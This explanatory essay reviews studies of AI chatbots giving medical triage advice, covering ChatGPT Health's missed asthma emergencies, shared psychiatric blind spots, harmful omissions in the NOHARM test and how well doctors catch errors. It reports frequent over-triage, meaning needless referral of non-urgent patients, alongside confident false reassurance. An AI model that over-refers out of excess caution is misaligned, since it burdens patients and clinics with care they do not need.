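Changing the threshold helps only if the model estimates risk well. If the model puts an asthma patient's risk at 0.5% when it is really 5%, the developer would have to set the threshold below 0.5% to catch that patient, and the model would then refer huge numbers of people who really are at low risk. Correcting the estimate would be better, but somebody first has to notice that it is wrong.

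### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, February 2026) is the best-known evidence of referral failures. ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses) and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases (83 of 128).

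The 52% comes from only two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The researchers wrote each case with and without test results, and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms.

| Emergency | Responses that under-triaged it |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
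| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

The average describes none of these cases well. The tool came close to having a blind spot for the asthma case, but it handled the four textbook emergencies perfectly. If the researchers had included those four in the main result, the under-triage rate would have been 17%.

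ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was little help in spotting its errors. It averaged 79.3% when the tool was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, according to the peer review file of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. When the researchers compared responses to the same case, confidence didn't reliably predict which were correct.

Another failure concerned a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, but in none when the prompt also included normal blood results. Normal blood results don't make a suicidal patient safer, so they shouldn't have removed the referral.

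### Criticisms and retests

OpenAI told the medical magazine Pulse that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. One of the study's referees objected that the variations on each case hardly changed the answers. The prompts also forced the tool to pick one of four letters and told it not to ask questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. On the four asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the under-triage rate depended heavily on the format:

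- With the original prompts, it was 17%.
- When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, it was 50%.
- When they used the same rewritten cases but asked for a single letter, it was 21%.

The free answers looked worst partly because of the scoring. They typically told patients to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. The four-letter scale has no option for such advice, so the graders counted it as "within 24 to 48 hours".

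The models did badly on the asthma case without measurements in every format. Only seven of 42 responses recommended sending the patient straight to an emergency department. But a physician who audited some of the answers didn't think the patient clearly needed to go, since he could still speak in full sentences. If the original panel of three physicians was right, models from three companies made the same error, but if the auditor was right, most of these answers weren't errors.

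52% is not a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and it doesn't show how the tool compares with doctors, because no ordinary doctors took the test. But the test's format doesn't explain why the same tool got every stroke right and nearly every asthma case wrong.

Real patients may also get worse advice than these tests suggest, because patients leave things out. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a British trial in which 1,298 adults worked through medical scenarios. The chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when researchers typed in the full scenarios, but only 34% when participants described the scenarios in conversation. Participants with a chatbot did no better than those who used their usual sources, typically a search engine.

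Newer models seem to miss fewer emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of high-risk cases in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### Missed psychiatric emergencies

A larger comparison, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), shows which emergencies several chatbots miss together. Each chatbot received 112 written psychiatric cases, including 28 emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%) and made 763 over-triage errors.

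The 23 misses came from nine of the emergencies, and two of those nine accounted for 12 of the misses. Seven chatbots from four companies missed the same patient, who had severe panic, had barely eaten or slept for days and couldn't stay safe without supervision. The chatbots often noted how badly such patients were doing but gave less urgent advice because there was no suicide plan or violence.

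The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that sent patients to a doctor whenever the chatbot was unsure would have caught none of those emergencies.

Most of the over-triage looks easier to fix. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in their thresholds. Adjusting each chatbot's thresholds improved accuracy without increasing missed emergencies, although the researchers tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases.

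Two clinicians rating the urgency of the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time, and a clinician and a chatbot did so 58.2% of the time. Some of the chatbots' apparent errors may therefore not be errors, especially in the middle of the scale. An AI model wrote the cases, and few of the clinicians had recorded specialties, so the comparison with human experts is rough.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

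Triage tests cover only how urgently a patient needs care. The NOHARM test, from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), covers the rest of the advice. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, plus ten variations of each. For every case, at least three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. An AI system can therefore lose marks by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something the patient needs.

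The latest version, with results from 2026, focuses on 20 general models and four specialised clinical tools. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice.

Omissions are hard to notice because nothing in the answer looks wrong. A pharmacist may query a dangerous drug that a model recommends, but if the model leaves out an urgent test, neither the pharmacist nor the patient has anything to query. *IatroBench* (2026) found harmful omissions even in models that almost never give harmful advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 out of a worst possible 3 for harmful advice, but its average for harmful omissions was 1.13. A test of harmful advice alone would have rated it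 among the safest models.

The 80% figure may exaggerate the problem. Wu and colleagues say their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The cases also came from outpatient care, where emergencies are uncommon.

NOHARM also suggests that errors recur by type of case. Results on different versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, so its 1,100 tasks contain about as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated ones.

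### Do doctors catch these errors?

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 US physicians each worked through six of the cases. Physicians gave better advice with access to GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or GPT-5.4's, so the physicians and GPT-5.4 missed partly different things.

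A second model can also help. Advice reviewed by a model from another company scored 2.6 percentage points higher on the study's main measure than advice reviewed by the model that wrote it. The gain depended on a strong model doing the final review.

Evidence from real clinics is older. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024 at Kenyan clinics where staff could use GPT-4o. The reviewers found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' own initial notes and potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the model's responses. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the model commented on the clinicians' work instead of seeing patients itself, but they show that ordinary care also contains many errors.

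The clinicians were an unreliable check on the model. They fully or partly followed 67 of its 115 harmful responses, although follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result. The model was also an imperfect check on the clinicians, reducing the risk in only 118 of the 547 consultations where their notes raised concerns.

### Ranking the failures

An error is likely to do more damage if it recurs on a type of case, if the model expresses high confidence in it, if it prevents the referral that would expose it, or if whoever would check the advice makes the same error.

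| Failure, worst first | Recurs? | Confident? | Removes the referral? | Backup shares it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring patients with an emergency that other advisers also miss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reassuring patients with an emergency that most doctors would recognise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Setting the referral threshold too high | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Leaving out a necessary test or follow-up | Often | Often | Often | Sometimes |
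| Referring patients needlessly | Often | Often | No | Rarely |
| Making scattered mistakes that change when the patient asks again | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |

The order follows from how many errors nobody catches in time:

share of errors not caught = 1 − (chance that the patient sees a backup in time) × (chance that the backup gets it right)

Suppose a model confidently tells 10,000 patients with an emergency to stay at home. If only 20% see someone else in time, and the people they see are right half the time, 9,000 patients never get the right advice. If 80% saw someone else in time, and those people were right 90% of the time, the number would be 2,800.

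In this example, getting more patients to the backup matters more than improving the backup. If the backup becomes 90% reliable but still sees only 20% of the patients, the number falls from 9,000 to 8,200. If 80% of the patients see the original backup, it falls to 6,000. False reassurance is therefore especially dangerous, because it stops patients from reaching anyone who could correct it.

Needless referrals rank low in the table because hospitals can detect them. When a patient goes to hospital unnecessarily, the hospital examines them and has a record of the examination. Needless referrals would rank higher wherever hospitals are so full that these visits delay emergency treatment.

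A threshold that is too high can harm more patients than a single blind spot, but it ranks lower because testers can find it with ordinary cases and developers can adjust it. Omissions come next because clinicians often read the advice first and can add what is missing, though the physicians in the NOHARM study often didn't. If a patient reads the advice without a clinician and the missing step is urgent, an omission is as bad as false reassurance.

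Some remedies work even when nobody knows where the blind spots are. Advice to stay at home can include which changes should send the patient to hospital and how soon to seek help if they don't improve. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' tests, 60% of the free-form answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient could check or report. This gives a wrongly reassured patient a reason to go back, though it doesn't correct the model's judgment.

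### When the overall error rate should come first

There is a good case for choosing a model by its overall error rate and dealing with blind spots afterwards. The overall rate is much easier to measure, and it includes everyone who gets bad advice, even patients with problems no tester thought to examine. A developer who concentrates on a few famous failures could fix the asthma case but make the model slightly worse for everybody else.

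This view is right when patients ask once and act on the answer, because they have no backup. It is also right when one model is far more accurate than another. In the example above, 90% of the worst errors went uncaught, compared with 28% when patients had good access to a reliable backup. A model that made only the worst errors would still do less harm than another model if its error rate were below about 31% of the other's. In NOHARM, the worst system risked severe harm in more than eight times as many cases as the best, so the overall rate would be enough to choose between them.

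The overall error rate has to account for how much harm each error does. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B had the same overall accuracy, 49.1%, but DeepSeek missed none of the 28 emergencies and Qwen missed eight.

Where patients can still see a doctor, the four questions matter most for choosing between models of similar accuracy. This situation is common. On the original ChatGPT Health prompts, all six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested scored between 80.8% and 85.8%. With scores that close, a hospital would learn more from which patients each model fails, and whether its own doctors would catch those failures, than from the scores.
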